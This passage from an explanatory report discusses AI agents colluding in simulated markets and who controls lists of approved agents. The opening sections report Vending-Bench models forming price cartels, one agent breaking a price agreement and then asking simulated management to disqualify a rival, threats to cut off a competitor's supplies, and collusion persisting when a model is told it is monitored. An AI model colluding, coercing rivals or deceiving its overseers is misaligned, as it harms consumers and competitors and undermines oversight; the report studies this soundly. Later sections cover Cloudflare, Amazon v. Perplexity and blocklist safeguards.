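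Agents have more freedom in Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which each model runs a vending machine for a year. In the "arena" version, several models compete at one location and can email one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it, and GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude either.

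Newer models have not become steadily less likely to fix prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found fewer price cartels than with earlier models, but its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the later Fable 5 formed them in 9 of 12 runs of a different business simulation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act but later proposed minimum prices or dividing up the products.

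Some agents also tried to weaken or remove competitors:

- GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks, then charged $2.14 itself. When Opus 5 matched that price, Sol asked the simulated management to penalise or disqualify it, as Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, recounts.
- Opus 5 offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices, according to TechFeed.
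- An early version of Claude Mythos Preview made a competitor depend on it for supplies, then threatened to cut them off unless it could dictate the competitor's prices. This example comes from *Andon Labs*, an online digest of the tests.
- One model paid competitors to leave the market and then raised its prices, according to Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies*.

Lee describes another kind of experiment, in which two firms divided a market. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents could each sell two products, and each withdrew from the product that its rival could make more cheaply.

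None of these experiments shows several agents agreeing to refuse an outsider. Sol's complaint is perhaps the most relevant to shared blocklists, because Sol was trying to get a rival removed for breaking an agreement that Sol had broken first. The managers never acted on any report, so the test doesn't show what would have happened if the complaint had worked. Researchers could adapt Tran and Yu's method to study boycotts directly. They could add a cheaper, honest seller to one copy of a market, force one established agent to vouch for the seller, and see whether the other agents punished the one that vouched.

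Instructions alone may not prevent collusion. In *Position* (2026), a small DeepSeek model told to maximise profit gained 44% of the extra profit available from collusion. Telling it that it would be monitored reduced this only to 28%, and giving it a definition of a cartel pushed its prices above the monopoly level. *Institutional AI* (2026) compared a written ban on collusion with external penalties. Lee reports that the penalties reduced collusion and the written ban did not.

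### Who controls the lists of approved agents

A company that approves agents can exclude sellers and customers without any conspiracy. This became a public dispute in August 2025, when Cloudflare introduced a category called "signed agents". Cloudflare handles traffic for about a fifth of websites. Developers apply to Cloudflare, their agents sign requests, and website owners can choose to let the agents in. Visa and Mastercard also keep approved lists for their Know Your Agent checks.

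Critics objected that nobody should need one company's permission to send an agent across the web. They argued that a developer could instead publish a key on its own website, where anyone could check it. A small developer left off Cloudflare's list might find much of the web closed to its agents, and Cloudflare also sells the tools that block them.

Cloudflare argues that websites need a way to tell a customer's agent from a malicious bot, and that their owners make the final decision. The signatures use a proposed open standard, and in October 2025 Cloudflare also suggested a common format that would let anyone publish a list of agents. An open format makes it easier to compete with Cloudflare's list, but many website owners will probably keep whatever list their provider offers by default. The share of websites that use other lists would therefore be better evidence of whether developers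 have a real choice than the open format is.

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon said the agent had disguised itself as an ordinary browser, and that outside agents should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision about whether to serve them. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same rights as that customer, and accused Amazon of bullying a competitor to protect its advertising business. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued, but an appeals court put the order on hold.

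Amazon has a strong argument that agents should identify themselves, since a shop can't investigate a faulty or fraudulent agent that looks like a human customer. But identified agents are also easier to exclude for commercial reasons, and Amazon has shopping agents of its own. Because Amazon acted alone, the law on group boycotts would not normally apply. An excluded rival would usually have to show that Amazon had abused monopoly power, which is harder to prove. If Amazon published its security requirements and applied them equally to its own agents, it would be easier to see whether a refusal was about safety or competition.

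### Safeguards and their cost

Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, American law has not generally required a group to explain an expulsion or hear an appeal, so marketplaces would have to adopt most safeguards voluntarily. Some of these safeguards weaken deterrence. The deployer in the earlier example, with 200 jobs a month, could save $7,000 by cheating for a month but would lose $12,000 in profit if buyers excluded it for a year.

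**Stated reasons** let an honest seller correct a mistake, but they can also show a dishonest one how it was caught. If a retailer planted errors in a list to test a seller, naming the errors would help the seller pass the next test. Reasons can also identify the customer who complained, and customers who fear retaliation may keep quiet. If these problems cut the chance of exclusion after a fraud from 80% to 50%, the expected penalty would fall from $9,600 to $6,000, and cheating for a month would be profitable. The seller could instead receive only the date, the type of complaint and a summary, while an independent reviewer saw the full evidence.

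**Notice** gives a seller time to respond before it loses its customers. A dishonest deployer could use a week's notice to cheat on about 47 more jobs and save another $1,600. The marketplace can prevent most of this by holding the seller's payments in escrow for the week, which would only delay an honest seller's income.

Appeals are probably worth the lost deterrence if reviewers are reasonably accurate. Suppose a list names 40 of the 50 frauds in a market of 1,000 deployers, along with 19 honest ones. Appeals clear 15 of the honest deployers but also four of the frauds. The chance that a fraud is on the list drops from 80% to 72%, so the expected penalty falls to about $8,600, still more than the $7,000 gain from fraud. Honest deployers drop from 32% of the list to 10%. A fee for each appeal would discourage hopeless ones, but the marketplace should refund it when an appeal succeeds.

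Letting exclusions **expire** limits the harm from mistakes that appeals miss, and can make victims more willing to report cheats, as in Ali and Miller's model. To deter the deployer, exclusion must last more than seven months if it is certain to follow the fraud, and more than 14 months if the chance of exclusion is 50%. Longer exclusion adds little deterrence if the deployer can return through a new $200 company. It then mainly affects deployers with established names, including honest ones that were wrongly listed.

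**Competing lists** give a wrongly accused seller a chance to trade with buyers who use another list. But if two lists each serve half of the buyers and only one lists the cheat, the cheat gains $7,000 and loses only $6,000, so cheating is still profitable. The lists can deter more cheating if they share evidence of fraud and judge it separately, as the cement manufacturers did.

Who pays for a list will also affect how fair it is. Operators that charge sellers could attract more of them by being lenient with fraudulent ones. Buyers would pay for a list that catches fraud, but they lose little when it excludes an honest seller whose rivals offer the same service. An operator funded only by buyers would therefore probably spend too little on appeals.
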